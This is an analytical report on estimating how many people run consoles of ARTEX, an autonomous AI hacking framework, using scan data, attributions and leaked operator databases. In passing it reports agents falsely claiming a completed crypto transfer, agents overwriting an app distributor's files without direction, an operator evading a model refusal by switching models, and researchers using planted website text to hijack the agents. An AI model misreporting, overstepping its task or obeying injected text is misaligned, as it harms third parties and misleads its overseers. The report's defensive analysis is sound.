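Suppose one person runs ARTEX for ten weeks on a server that gets a new address every week, another rents 300 servers and installs ARTEX on all of them from one template, and ten other people share a single console.

| Case | Addresses seen over ten weeks | Addresses seen on one day | Servers | Deployments | Operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, new address every week | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
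| 300 servers built from one template | 300 | 300 | 300 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten people sharing one console | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 10 |
| Total | 311 | 302 | 302 | 3 | 3 or 12 |

A console shared by ten people has one operator if they are colleagues working as a group, and ten if they are strangers who each paid for access.

A snapshot count removes the error caused by the moving server, which has only one address on any given day. It does not correct for the template, which accounts for almost the whole total either way, and no scan would reveal the ten people.

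Even on a single day, the number of addresses can differ from the number of servers. A machine with 50 addresses can show the same console at all of them, and a scanner will record 50 consoles. Several machines can also share one address by using different ports. Intezer counted each address once, so it would record those machines as one.

### The Censys snapshot

In a study for Censys released on November 5, Silas Cutler made the only published attempt to estimate the number of deployments from addresses. Censys found its 1,465 hosts on November 3 and 4 by page title and Next.js files. Durumeric and colleagues describe these hosts as "IP-addressed", so Censys counted the same unit as Intezer, IP addresses, although "host" suggests a machine.

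Many of the hosts were near-copies of each other. According to Alum's account of the Censys post, 493 were in address space belonging to the hosting company PEG Tech and 157 in that of another, Yancy Limited. Censys left out these 650 hosts, 44% of the total, to reach its figure of 815.

The PEG Tech consoles were spread over 13 networks of 256 addresses each, and about one in seven of those 3,328 addresses had an ARTEX console. Across the IPv4 internet, Censys found one console for roughly every three million addresses. The 157 consoles at Yancy Limited were more spread out than PEG Tech's, mostly within a single range of about 65,000 addresses.

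### Why Censys infers a template

Censys concluded that the servers' uniform layout came from a provisioning template (a saved disk image or script that builds every new server in the same way) and not from hundreds of separate operators. The PEG Tech servers all had the same open ports. Those at Yancy Limited shared a setup that included a mail server and CyberPanel, a program for managing websites. An ARTEX console has no obvious use for a mail server, so 157 people setting up ARTEX independently are unlikely to have all added one.

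The mail server could also have come from a standard image that the hosting company gives every customer, in which case it would not help identify who installed ARTEX. But a standard image without ARTEX would not explain why so many customers in a few small networks had chosen the same new hacking tool. The density of the PEG Tech consoles is therefore better evidence than the matching software.

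Even if one template built a whole block, a single operator might not control all of it. A reseller could rent out servers with ARTEX already installed, each to a different customer. A security company could also set up hundreds of identical decoys to study attackers. According to Alum, Censys thinks someone is buying servers in bulk and putting ARTEX on them, which is the simplest of these explanations.

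The 493 addresses at PEG Tech may also belong to far fewer machines. Some hosting companies sell servers with a hundred or more addresses each, often to customers who run many websites and want them to look unrelated. If ARTEX were installed on a handful of such servers and listened on every address, a scan could show the same ports open at all 493.

SSH keys could help distinguish these possibilities. SSH is the usual way to log in to a remote server, and a server normally creates its own key when it is first set up. Different keys at 493 addresses would suggest separate installations. A single key could mean either one machine with many addresses or many machines copied from one disk image without the key being replaced. Neither Censys nor anyone else has published such a comparison for the ARTEX blocks.

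Sudden jumps in other frameworks' counts suggest that ARTEX is not the only one deployed in batches. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026), which gives daily counts for 15 frameworks, shows the number of exposed PentestCode instances tripling to more than 600 on November 23. One buyer using a template could easily have installed the roughly 400 new instances, since that many strangers are unlikely to have installed the same program on the same day. A change in Shadowserver's scan would also produce the same jump.

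### What the blocks say about the hosting companies

The public registers that connect an address to PEG Tech or Yancy Limited list the company that holds the address space, not the customer using it. Some customers sublet their servers, so the company may not know who the final user is. Censys does not claim that either company runs the consoles, and Alum adds that some of the consoles probably belong to authorised testers.

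A large cluster of servers at one hosting company is weak evidence even that the company was careless. Someone who wants several hundred servers will look for low prices and plenty of free addresses, and will put all the servers in the same place if the first few work. If that buyer had picked another company, the cluster would have appeared there. Evidence against a hosting company would have to concern its conduct, such as ignoring complaints about these servers.

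The companies' billing records, unlike a scan, would show whether the 493 addresses went to one customer or to many, and how many machines were involved.

### Why 815 is not a number of operators

Censys reached the figure of 815 by removing the two largest blocks of hosts and counting every other host separately. Counting each block as one deployment would bring the total to 817. Someone with five identical servers at a smaller company would still count five times, unless Censys also looked for small batches, which the published accounts don't mention.

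People who build their servers by hand are also likely to be counted more than once. An operator might have one console at a German hosting company and another in Singapore, installed a month apart from different forks. The two would be distinct deployments, and look distinct, but have the same owner. An operator who expects scanners to look for clusters can deliberately vary the ports and page titles.

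Other errors lead to an undercount. A console shared by several independent customers has several operators but appears as one entry, and the two blocks might have hundreds of operators between them if a reseller is involved. Censys could not count consoles behind firewalls. TechRadar reports that Censys considers the true number of deployments "likely higher".

There could be fewer or more operators than the 815 consoles. If the typical operator had two consoles, there would be about 400 operators. If two independent people shared each console, there would be about 1,600. Operators with several consoles seem more common than shared consoles, since a server is cheap and a shared console lets each user see what the others are attacking, but nobody has measured this.

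Not every report kept the caution in Censys' wording. Poireault did, writing of "seemingly distinct deployments". TechRadar dropped it and called the 815 "unique installations", which is also wrong because a server built from a template has its own installation. The TechRadar article opens with "around 1,500 malicious instances" but later says that not all of them are malicious.

### From 1,465 to 8,427

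Intezer counted 6,962 more addresses than Censys. Most of the gap exists because Censys took a snapshot, while Intezer kept a cumulative count that ran three weeks longer.

By November 4, the last day of Censys' scan, Intezer's running total was an estimated 5,200 or so addresses, with about 2,200 of them online. These figures adjust the earlier estimate, which was for November 5. The gap then divides as follows.

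| Part of the gap | Approximate number of addresses |
|---|---|
| First seen after November 4 | 3,200 |
| Seen earlier, but offline by the time of the Censys scan | 3,000 |
| Probably online during the scan, but not in Censys' count | 750 |

The two larger parts result from the counting method and would exist even if Censys and Validin had identical scanners. The remaining 750 is less certain. Within the weekly range that The Hacker News gives, it falls to about 500 if new consoles appeared more slowly before November 4 than after it, and rises to about 1,000 if they appeared faster before that date.

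Differences in port coverage could explain anywhere from about a third of this remainder to all of it. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys finds 97% of services on the 100 most common ports, but only 62% of services across all ports. About a quarter of ARTEX consoles were on ports other than 8787. If Censys found 97% of the consoles on 8787 and 62% of the others, it would have found about 1,940 of the 2,200 and missed 260. If it covered 8787 no better than the average port, it would have found only about 1,360, fewer than it did find.

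Censys may also have missed forks with a new title but the old icon, which Intezer's search would find. Nobody has published how many such consoles were online in early November, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Censys also removes services soon after they stop responding. Durumeric and colleagues write that its customers care more about accuracy than coverage, and that Censys favours accuracy when the two conflict. A server down for maintenance on November 3 could therefore have dropped out of Censys's count but stayed in Intezer's, which required only one earlier sighting. The counts could also differ because some networks refuse connections from scanners they recognise or from certain countries, and two companies scanning from different places will not be blocked by all the same networks.

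The published totals are not enough to work out how much each of these causes contributed. That would require comparing the two lists of addresses for November 3 and 4 and checking why each missing console was missing. The overlap between the lists could also be used to estimate the total number of exposed consoles, including those both companies missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked. If Validin's data had 2,200 consoles, Censys had 1,465, and 1,300 were on both lists, then Validin had found 89% of the consoles on Censys' list. If it had also found 89% of all exposed consoles, the total would be about 2,480. The true number would probably be higher, because the two scanners are likely to miss the same consoles, such as those on rare ports.

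Shadowserver's daily scans can be used to check the later part of Intezer's data. Shadowserver found about 3,850 exposed frameworks on November 17. ARTEX made up around 70% on most days that week, which gives about 2,700 consoles. Intezer's figures imply that at most about 3,100 were online when its final week began the next day. The two organisations scan independently, and a 13% difference is small given all the differences between the Censys and Intezer totals. A reasonable estimate for mid-November is about 3,000 exposed addresses at a time.

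### Addresses and machines in the Torpig botnet

Researchers who study botnets, which are groups of infected computers that obey an attacker, have long had to estimate the number of machines from the number of addresses. *Your Botnet Is My Botnet* (2009), by Stone-Gross, Cova, Cavallaro and colleagues, describes how the researchers took over a botnet called Torpig for ten days. They worked out which domain names the infected computers would contact next and registered those names first, so that the computers reported to them.

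Each computer infected with Torpig sent an identifier derived from its hard disk, which stayed the same when its address changed, so researchers could count addresses and machines in the same traffic. ARTEX researchers have no such identifier. Over the ten days, the Torpig researchers saw about 1.25 million addresses but about 183,000 machines, or nearly seven addresses per machine. Within any single hour, the two counts were close.

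Most of the difference came from home internet connections, where the provider assigns the address and may change it. Padmanabhan, Dhamdhere, Aben and colleagues studied these changes in *Reasons Dynamic Addresses Change* (2016), using about 3,000 measurement devices around the world. They found 20 providers that gave customers new addresses on a fixed schedule, usually after a multiple of 24 hours. Addresses also changed after power cuts and network failures.

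Durumeric and colleagues name cloud computing as another source of turnover, because cloud customers can set servers to start and stop automatically as demand changes. They cite work by Antonakakis and colleagues as the clearest demonstration of the damage. When those researchers tried to combine scans from successive days, the changing addresses made the data much less consistent.

Dividing Intezer's 8,427 by seven to get about 1,200 ARTEX servers would be wrong. The Torpig ratio of addresses to computers comes from a different decade, and it depended on how long the researchers watched. It was close to one over an hour and almost seven over ten days. Intezer's window lasted 177 days, so if ARTEX servers had changed address as often as Torpig's home computers, the ratio would be far above seven.

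ARTEX consoles almost certainly do not change addresses on the daily schedule a provider sets for home customers. A rented server normally keeps its address until the customer gives it up or asks for another. An ARTEX operator moves when a target blocks the address, the hosting company closes the account, or a cheaper offer comes along. Some operators will move every few days and others never, and the average can shift within weeks if hosting companies start to act on complaints.

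The crawl data would fit either 8,427 people who each install ARTEX once and lose interest after a couple of weeks, or about 3,000 servers that stay in use and go through two or three addresses each. Both would produce a total above 8,000, short lifespans and roughly 3,000 consoles online at a time. The real situation is presumably a mixture that includes some large batches.

Dividing by a ratio would not correct for those batches either. All 493 addresses at PEG Tech showed a console within the same two days, so address changes over time can't explain them. The number of addresses per operator there depends on how many servers, or addresses per server, the buyer paid for. Censys found that the two blocks made up 44% of its snapshot. The same share of Intezer's total would be about 3,700 addresses, leaving about 4,700 outside the blocks. But replacing every server once would double the blocks'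 contribution to a cumulative count, while keeping the same servers throughout would make their share much smaller than 44%. Intezer could find the actual share by grouping its 8,427 addresses by network and server layout, as Censys did with its own.

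## Who runs the consoles, and where

Intezer's list of addresses contains no names. Researchers can still learn something from each console's language, its network and the other software on the same server. Investigators of particular intrusions have linked ARTEX to a few attackers, and Check Point read the databases of ten consoles whose owners had left them open by mistake. Each kind of evidence covers only some of the 8,427 addresses, and most kinds cover only a small share.

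### The language of the interface

Of the consoles with a readable title, 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and about 1% in Korean. The Hacker News warns that these shares reflect the language of the installed build, which may not be the operator's own.

ARTEX began as a Chinese program, and the English translation appeared only on the day of the removal, so a tester in Madrid who installed it in September would almost certainly have a Chinese console. The interface may not have been much of an obstacle, because a browser can translate a web page and the large language models accept instructions in Spanish as well as in Chinese. An English console is slightly better evidence of the operator's language, since someone who reads Chinese easily has little reason to prefer the translation. But programmers all over the world work in English, so an English console is almost no help in identifying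 the operator's country.

The percentages also count addresses, so one person with hundreds of identical servers counts as much as hundreds of people with one server each. In Censys' snapshot, two blocks of servers built from templates made up 44% of the hosts. If they made up the same share of Intezer's readable consoles and all had the Chinese interface, the remaining consoles would be 64% Chinese, 34% English and 2% Korean. Nobody has published the languages of the two blocks, so this calculation only tests how far one or two bulk buyers could move the result. Such an effect might help explain why the English share is only 19% when the translation was so popular on GitHub.

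The Korean share is around 80 addresses, or fewer if many titles were unreadable. South Korean banks were the first publicly known victims, which gave Korean security staff a reason to try the tool. The figure would be the same if a criminal ran these consoles, or if one person ran them all on a batch of 80 servers.

### Where the addresses, servers and operators are

The company that holds an IP address, the server that uses it, and the customer who rents the server can be in three different countries. Public registers list the company's country, which may not be where the server is, because companies lease addresses to each other across borders.

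Researchers can check a server's position by timing its replies. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a computer in Frankfurt gets a reply within two milliseconds of sending a request, the server can't be much more than 200 kilometres away, even if the register lists it elsewhere. Timing doesn't locate the customer, who can log in from anywhere and often does so through a relay that hides their own address.

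The published figures on ARTEX include little geographic information and don't show which country has the most consoles. The Hacker News's summary of Intezer's count gives languages and ports but no countries. Alum lists Hunt.io's results only as totals for each search method. Censys looked at networks, but Alum names only the two with the template blocks, PEG Tech and Yancy Limited, and not those of the other 815 hosts. A ranking by country would in any case reflect where servers are cheap and easy to rent.

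The South Korean bank intrusions show that a server's location can be a misleading guide to where its operator lives. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) lists "Hong Kong cyberattack infrastructure" among its keywords, so a map of ARTEX servers would have put this operator in Hong Kong. But according to The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026), CrowdStrike found personal details linked to the suspected attacker while analysing sessions of an AI coding tool and the servers used in the campaign. The details pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong, a province of mainland China.

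CrowdStrike could not confirm that the 26-year-old was the attacker (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*). Personal details on an attacker's server can belong to the attacker, to someone whose identity the attacker used, or to a previous victim. Such files and sessions are still much better evidence of where a person is than an IP address is, but CrowdStrike had them for only one campaign.

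### Other tools on the same servers

Poireault reports that 155 of the 1,465 hosts Censys found, or 10.6%, also ran at least one other program that Censys classes as a threat. These programs include other AI attack frameworks, reconnaissance and tunnelling tools, and software for controlling compromised machines, such as VShell, Cobalt Strike and AdaptixC2.

Authorised testers and criminals use many of the same programs, so the 10.6% is not the share of operators who are criminals, or even a minimum for that share. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product for red teams, and criminals use pirated copies of it. Censys also classes ScopeSentry, the older scanning tool from ARTEX's developer, as a threat. An administrator who ran ScopeSentry and ARTEX together to test the company's own network would be among the 155.

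Many attackers will have nothing suspicious next to their ARTEX console, because they control stolen machines from a different server. Separating the two is sensible, since an attacker who loses one server still has the other.

Two invented mixtures of operators show how little the figure settles. Both produce exactly 155 hosts with another tool.

| | Attackers' hosts | With another tool | Everyone else's hosts | With another tool | Attackers' share of all hosts |
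|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few attackers | 100 | 50 | 1,365 | 105 | 7% |
| Many attackers | 1,000 | 140 | 465 | 15 | 68% |

In the first mixture the attackers' share is below 10.6%, so that figure is not a lower bound. Nobody knows how often each group keeps other tools on the same machine, so the attackers' share can't be calculated from the 155 hosts.

The share also depends on which hosts are counted. If none of the roughly 650 servers in the two template blocks had another listed tool, all 155 hosts that did would be among the remaining 815, or 19% of them.

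CyberStrikeAI appeared on 70 of the hosts. Censys also found PentAGI, HexStrike AI and RedAmon beside ARTEX. Censys' Silas Cutler suggested that operators "appear to be using multiple agent frameworks side by side". At least one group of attackers, the one in the Indian warning, combined ARTEX, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI. But a consultant comparing frameworks would also install several, probably on the same rented server.

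Another 43 ARTEX hosts ran language-model gateway or reseller software. A gateway passes requests on to several model providers, keeps the account keys in one place and records how much each user spends. ARTEX needs a model to work, and its agents send an enormous number of requests, so a gateway is useful to any heavy user. Resellers use the same kind of software to sell access to models, sometimes to people who cannot or do not want to open an account with the provider. Poireault takes the finding as a sign that access to models is becoming part of the attackers' infrastructure. That may be right, but ordinary companies also run gateways to control their spending, and it is impossible to tell from a gateway on a server whom the agents are attacking.

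The 32 hosts with open file directories are more informative because any visitor can list and download the files. The directories contained tools for different stages of an attack: implants, which stay on a compromised machine and take orders; stagers, small programs that fetch and start larger ones; and kits for moving through a network after the first break-in. Professional red teams have all of these tools too, but the files may also include a list of targets, a victim's documents or a contract for a test. An investigator could probably sort many of the 32 into attackers and testers in a few hours, which is not possible from a login page alone.

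The three groups include at most 230 hosts, or 16% of the total, because some of the gateways and open directories may be on the 155 hosts already counted. For the other 84% or more, the only clue to the operator in these figures is ARTEX itself.

### The attackers whom investigators have identified

Security companies and one government agency have publicly tied ARTEX to attackers, whom they describe in four ways. Poireault lists three of these descriptions. The fourth comes from CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (October 29, 2026).

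| Attacker | Who made the link | Targets | What the accounts report about identity and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed | CrowdStrike | South Korean financial institutions | A financially motivated Chinese speaker, with moderate confidence |
| Storm-0940 | Microsoft, as reported by Poireault | Customers of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' IT | Aligned with the Chinese state; no confidence level reported |
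| Vapor Panda | CrowdStrike | "Multiple high-value targets" | An espionage group; CrowdStrike uses "Panda" for groups it links to China |
| Crafty Falcon | CERT-In, India's computer emergency team, as reported by Poireault | Financial and cryptocurrency organisations | No country or confidence level reported |

Each of these attributions combines a claim that the attacker used ARTEX with a claim about who the attacker was, and the evidence for the two can differ greatly. Investigators who find an attacker's server, as CrowdStrike did in the Korean case, can usually establish the use of ARTEX directly. Claims about the attacker's identity normally depend on language, working hours, choice of targets and resemblance to earlier attacks.

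CrowdStrike's "moderate confidence" applies to this second kind of claim. Intelligence analysts generally use the phrase for a conclusion that is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks enough corroboration for higher confidence. CrowdStrike's title calls the attacker unknown. According to Alum, the campaign ended in data theft at seven institutions, so the harm is much better established than the attacker's identity.

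Microsoft's name for a group also suggests how confident it is about the group's identity, since it uses "Storm" and a number for groups it is still trying to define and gives them a permanent name once it has settled who they are. The compromise of ConnectWise customers was nevertheless serious enough for the company to take several of its cloud services offline.

The four descriptions may cover fewer than four groups, because companies name attackers independently and often give the same group different names. Microsoft and CrowdStrike each described a Chinese espionage or state-aligned group using ARTEX in October, but it is unclear from the accounts cited here whether the two overlap. The unnamed attacker in CrowdStrike's Korean report and the group in CERT-In's warning both targeted financial firms.

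Three of the four named attackers have some link to China, by language or by alignment with the state. But the first users of a tool published in Chinese, by a developer who writes in Chinese, were always likely to be Chinese speakers, whether criminals, spies or testers. These links and the 80% of consoles in Chinese therefore don't show that ARTEX is mainly a Chinese weapon. The named attackers also make up a tiny part of the count. Even if each had used 50 addresses, they would account for 200 of the 8,427, or about 2%.

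### The reported breach at the CIA

In early December, Landymore (2026) wrote in *You Know the Fearsome AI Hacker That's Terrorizing the World Right Now?* that not even the CIA had been safe from ARTEX. The sentence links to a November 24 New York Times report on breaches of spy agencies' computer networks. It names no attacker and gives no evidence that ARTEX was used. Landymore's article is a light piece mainly about an experiment in which researchers tricked ARTEX into attacking itself.

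*ARTEX : tout savoir sur cette IA de cyberattaque* (Lazzaroni, 2026), a French account from the day after the New York Times report, is vaguer. It lists intelligence services among organisations "targeted or potentially concerned", which could mean a successful breach, a failed attempt or only a worry.

The CIA is a reported victim of ARTEX, but these two passages do not confirm this. Confirmation would require a statement from the agency or an investigator connecting the breach to an ARTEX server, as CrowdStrike's report does for the South Korean banks. Even then, the case would add only one operator to the known list and would not identify who runs the other consoles.

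### Inside ten operators' databases

*How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Check Point researchers found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some time, including the 1,608 live ones. Ten of them were so badly configured that they exposed their entire databases, which let the researchers read the operators' instructions, the agents' messages, the findings and the choice of language model.

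Most operators gave very few instructions after setting an objective. They occasionally asked whether a target had been compromised or changed the priorities. In one campaign against cryptocurrency services, an operator set 292 objectives and then entered nothing more. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages, nearly 1,400 per objective, and recorded 230 findings.

That campaign earned nothing. Antipov (2026) reports in *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата. Хакеры узнали настоящую цену ИИ* that the agents were told to move USDT, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, into the operator's wallet. After four days, some of them said they had done so, but the wallet's balance was still zero. They had sent a transfer request to a website, received a reply that meant the request had gone through, and mistaken this for the transfer itself.

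Gibson and Antipov between them describe three other operations, which went better without being great successes.

| Target | Duration | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten services that sell certificates for signing iPhone apps | October 14 to 29 | $700–1,500 | More than 300 certificates stolen, three of them usable |
| Thirteen sites in the trade in hacked game accounts | Five days | $180–360 | More than 190,000 logins found, about 6,000 of them working |
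| A cryptocurrency wallet holding about $600,000 | Not reported | Not reported | No money stolen, but the agents altered files at an app distribution service |

The certificates let people install iPhone apps from outside Apple's store, and they are sold on a grey market. The agents got most of their certificates through weak passwords and ordinary flaws in web applications. The campaign used 36 billion tokens, the word fragments by which model providers charge, at two to four cents per million. Each usable certificate cost roughly $230 to $500, and each working game account cost three to six cents. Check Point estimated the figure of 6,000 from a sample in which about 3.3% of the logins were valid.

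While hunting for the $600,000 wallet, the agents found a website that exposed the keys to its cloud storage. The keys let them change the files of a service that distributes iPhone apps, and they overwrote some. With that access, an attacker could have replaced apps that customers were about to install. The owners restored the original file. The attack appears to be the supply-chain compromise that Gibson says an agent found and carried out without human direction. It could have done more damage than the operator had asked for, and it didn't bring the operator any closer to the money.

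The choice of model is poor evidence of nationality, because price and permissiveness would lead an attacker in any country to Chinese models. Those models were the most common in Check Point's databases, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, but three of the ten installations had American models set up. The researchers saw a model refuse on safety grounds only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and that operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models.

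The targets were mostly cryptocurrency services, gambling sites, payment companies and grey-market dealers. Gibson describes the campaigns as opportunistic and financially motivated. Several victims were in semi-legal trades themselves, and someone who deals in hacked accounts, for example, is unlikely to report an attack to the police.

The databases from the ten consoles show how some criminals use ARTEX, but they can't be used to estimate how many of its users are criminals. The ten were not a random sample. They were the consoles of people who had made an unusually bad mistake, about 0.6% of the live total, and the published accounts do not establish that all ten were attacking somebody. If Check Point had drawn ten consoles at random and found a criminal behind every one, criminals would very probably make up more than 70% of all operators, because at a true share of 70% that result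 would occur less than 3% of the time.

### Testers, researchers, hobbyists and decoys

The Hacker News attributes many consoles to researchers and red teams, and Alum attributes some to authorised testers. Neither gives a number, nor does any published count, so the share of the 8,427 consoles run by these groups is unknown.

There are good reasons to expect many legitimate users. Cisco Talos treats ARTEX and its competitors as penetration-testing and red-team tools that become dangerous when misused, and testing systems with permission is an established business. A consultancy that wants to know whether AI agents can do part of its work would naturally try the best-known framework. Companies that sell protection against ARTEX also have to run it to learn what their products should detect.

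Landymore's article describes an example of this kind of use, in which researchers at Baldur, a Danish security company, set ARTEX to work on their own domain. They had set one subdomain to point back to whichever machine looked it up, so ARTEX began to build tools for scanning itself. In a second round, they planted text on their website that got the agents to run a program giving Baldur control of the ARTEX machine. The agents at first treated the text as a possible trap, but ran the program after a series of fake error messages. The console was using real attack tools on a real target, and a scanner that had reached it would have recorded one more address with the right favicon.

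Hobbyists are harder to place. ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) describes a tool that automates hacking even for people with minimal computer skills. Such people may have read about ARTEX in October, rented a server for a few dollars and pointed the agents at a practice machine. Others will have pointed them at a stranger's website to see what would happen, which is an intrusion even if they meant no harm. Some of the consoles are decoys set up to study visitors, and nobody has counted the decoys or the hobbyists.

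How long a console stays up does not distinguish these groups. The median recorded life of 8 days could fit people who tried ARTEX and lost interest, a criminal campaign or a paid penetration test. The criminal campaigns with known lengths in Check Point's databases lasted four days, five days and a little over two weeks, and a paid penetration test often takes a week or two.

The difference between a test and an intrusion is the permission of the target's owner, which cannot be determined from the software. An operator can use the same console on a client's network one day and on someone else's without permission the next. The share of consoles that are malicious is therefore a slightly artificial measure. The share of malicious jobs would be more meaningful, but only the consoles' databases list the jobs.

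To estimate the share of consoles run by identified attackers, researchers could draw 200 addresses at random from Intezer's list and ask the hosting companies who the customers were and whether anyone had complained about them. If the companies answered, the estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points. Hosting companies rarely give customer details to private researchers, so a police force would be better placed to do this.

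Researchers could also check whether the 8,427 addresses appear in records of attacks, such as the logs of decoy servers. They could do this without anyone's cooperation, but they would miss many attackers. According to The Hacker News, ReversingLabs found that the agents replaced blocked addresses within minutes, so much of the attack traffic must come from addresses other than the console's. The check would also reveal little about testers, who should be attacking only their clients.

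### Operators whose consoles no scanner can see

These figures leave out operators who kept their consoles off the public internet. According to Gibson, Check Point expects that many operators run them behind firewalls or inside local networks.

Skilled attackers probably run some of the consoles that scans miss. They know how scanners work, and putting a console behind a firewall takes a few minutes. State-aligned groups also have more to lose than a beginner if somebody finds their servers. Novices are therefore probably overrepresented among the operators of visible consoles, and the poor results in Check Point's databases may not reflect what ARTEX can do for someone who knows how to direct it and checks its claims.

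Careful testers hide their consoles because a console can list the unrepaired weaknesses in a client's network. A company's own security team may run ARTEX inside the company's network, where outside scanners can't reach it. Nobody knows whether attackers run a larger or smaller share of the hidden consoles than of the exposed ones.

Skilled attackers also aren't always cautious. The Korean attacker stole data from seven financial institutions but left behind sessions and personal details that CrowdStrike found. The same applies, less strongly, to every attacker in the table of attributions, because investigators can describe only those who left traces or whose targets had good monitoring.

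CrowdStrike, Microsoft and CERT-In could help estimate how many consoles the scanners miss. They presumably know the addresses of at least some ARTEX servers from their investigations, and could look those up in Validin's or Censys' records for the dates of the attacks. If 3 out of 10 such servers had shown a console to the scanners, that would suggest the scanners find about a third of the consoles run by attackers who get caught. Ten servers would be a small sample. The estimate of hidden consoles would also likely be too low, because attackers who never get caught are probably better at hiding.

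## Whether the removal made ARTEX spread

The Hacker News argues that the developer withdrew the code to slow ARTEX down but failed, because new consoles then rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to about a thousand a week. The headline says new consoles showed up "anyway", which implies only that the removal didn't prevent them. The text goes further and presents the removal as the cause of the increase, saying that "the opposite happened" and introducing the weekly totals as evidence of "what the takedown actually did".

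The article combines three separate conclusions: that the removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, that it did not slow the spread, and that it sped it up. New installations from after October 8 would be enough to show the first. Showing either of the others requires an estimate of how many consoles would have appeared if Autumn-27 had left the code on GitHub.

### ARTEX kept spreading

The English consoles are better evidence than the 7,596 new addresses that people installed ARTEX after the removal. The English translation came out on October 8, so almost all of the English consoles, probably about 1,600, must be new installations. The new addresses alone don't prove that anyone installed ARTEX after the removal, because an old console that moves to a new server can also have a new address.

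Attackers also kept using ARTEX. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) summarises CrowdStrike's report on the espionage group Vapor Panda, which attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The attacks began on October 17, nine days after the removal. But the group may have had its copy since the summer, so this case shows continued use, not necessarily spread. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates malicious use of ARTEX to August at the latest, so some attackers had copies well before the removal.

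The removal did not stop the spread of ARTEX. The FBI lists four ways people could still get it in November: forks, versions in other languages, archived copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO.

### Growth before October 8

The Hacker News quotes two weekly rates, one for August and one for the period after the removal. Neither covers the five and a half weeks in between, when growth had already begun.

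Intezer had seen 831 addresses by October 8. At fewer than 10 a week, at most about 45 of them appeared in August. The other 790 or so appeared in the 38 days from September 1, or about 145 a week. If there were also up to 10 matches a week in June and July, from early testers or unrelated software, the average for September and early October falls to about 130. Either way, the weekly number of new consoles had grown more than tenfold since August while the code was still on GitHub. It later grew roughly eightfold, from about 145 to about 1,130.

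An average doesn't show whether the rate was still rising on October 8, and any estimate for November 24 depends heavily on whether it was. The table shows three patterns that all match the total for September 1 to October 8, each extended to November 24.

| Pattern from September 1 to October 8 | New consoles per week on October 8 | Total for October 9 to November 24 if the pattern had continued |
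|---|---|---|
| The same number every week | 145 | about 1,000 |
| A steady increase of about 50 a week, each week | 280 | about 3,000 |
| Doubling every 6.4 days | 600 | about 126,000 |

The actual total was 7,596. After the removal, ARTEX spread faster than the first two forecasts predicted but much more slowly than the doubling forecast.

New software often spreads by doubling at first and then levels off, and a tool for breaking into computers would run out of interested people before it could double seven more times in a row. Even if the removal had no effect, ARTEX could have grown from 10 a week in August to 600 in early October and then reached a plateau of 900 to 1,300. The removal could also have made it level off somewhat sooner. The totals are compatible with both explanations, so they can't support the claim that the removal failed to slow ARTEX.

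The early growth may also have come from very few people. Two template-built blocks in Censys' snapshot contained about 650 consoles. If both were already running by October 8, they made up most of the 831, and everyone else added only about 25 consoles a week in September. The rise among ordinary users after the removal would then be much steeper than eightfold.

### Publicity and bulk installation

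CrowdStrike published its report on the South Korean bank intrusions on October 7, one day before the removal. The FBI said the developer made the code unavailable "following reports of threat actor abuse". The publicity therefore probably prompted the removal, and it would also have prompted people to try ARTEX. If so, new consoles would have surged just after the removal even if the removal had made no difference.

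Weekly totals cannot separate two events a day apart. Daily totals would help only a little, because people take a few days to get round to installing a program and the crawler may take a few more to find it.

Later press coverage is a weaker explanation for the initial jump. CrowdStrike's Vapor Panda report came out on October 29. *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) covered the increased use of ARTEX and similar tools on November 2, and the FBI's alert followed on November 13. If the range of 900 to 1,300 new consoles a week covers the first weeks after the removal, as The Hacker News implies, the jump came before all of these. The weekly number also did not rise above that range as coverage grew, though the coverage may have kept it up by bringing in new users as earlier ones lost interest. *Chinese and North Korean state hackers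 add ARTEX AI framework* (Markovic, 2026) reported Microsoft's findings about state-backed users on November 27, three days after Intezer's data end, so it could not have affected the count.

Publicity can raise the count without adding users, because some operators move their consoles to new addresses after security companies publish the old ones.

Bulk installation, possibly unrelated to the news, may also explain some of the spread. If the two blocks' 44% share of Censys' snapshot also applies to the addresses first seen after the removal, perhaps two buyers were responsible for about 3,400 of the 7,596. Nobody knows why those buyers chose ARTEX or whether they noticed that the original code was gone.

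### The English translation

By November 24 the English translation had more than 6,900 forks and nearly 18,500 stars, according to The Hacker News. A star is a bookmark that also signals approval. The FBI estimates that the original received 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks, so the translation received about ten times as many in less than seven weeks.

A fork is only a copy of a project in somebody's GitHub account. That person still has to install the program on a server before there is a console to find, and many people who fork a project never do. Some want to change the code, and others want to keep a copy in case the original disappears. Conversely, anyone can download a public project without forking or starring it, and install that one download on 500 servers.

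If all of the roughly 1,600 English consoles came from the translation, it had more than four forks for every console found. The gap was wider at the peak on November 20, when The Hacker News reports a new fork about every two minutes, a pace of 720 a day. After the removal, new consoles averaged about 160 a day in all languages and about 34 a day in English.

Some people may have forked the translation to keep a copy in case it was removed like the earlier version. It had about 37 forks for every 100 stars, compared with about 18 for CyberStrikeAI while its owner still offered it on GitHub. Automated accounts could also have inflated the number of forks, and the totals don't show how many came from each cause.

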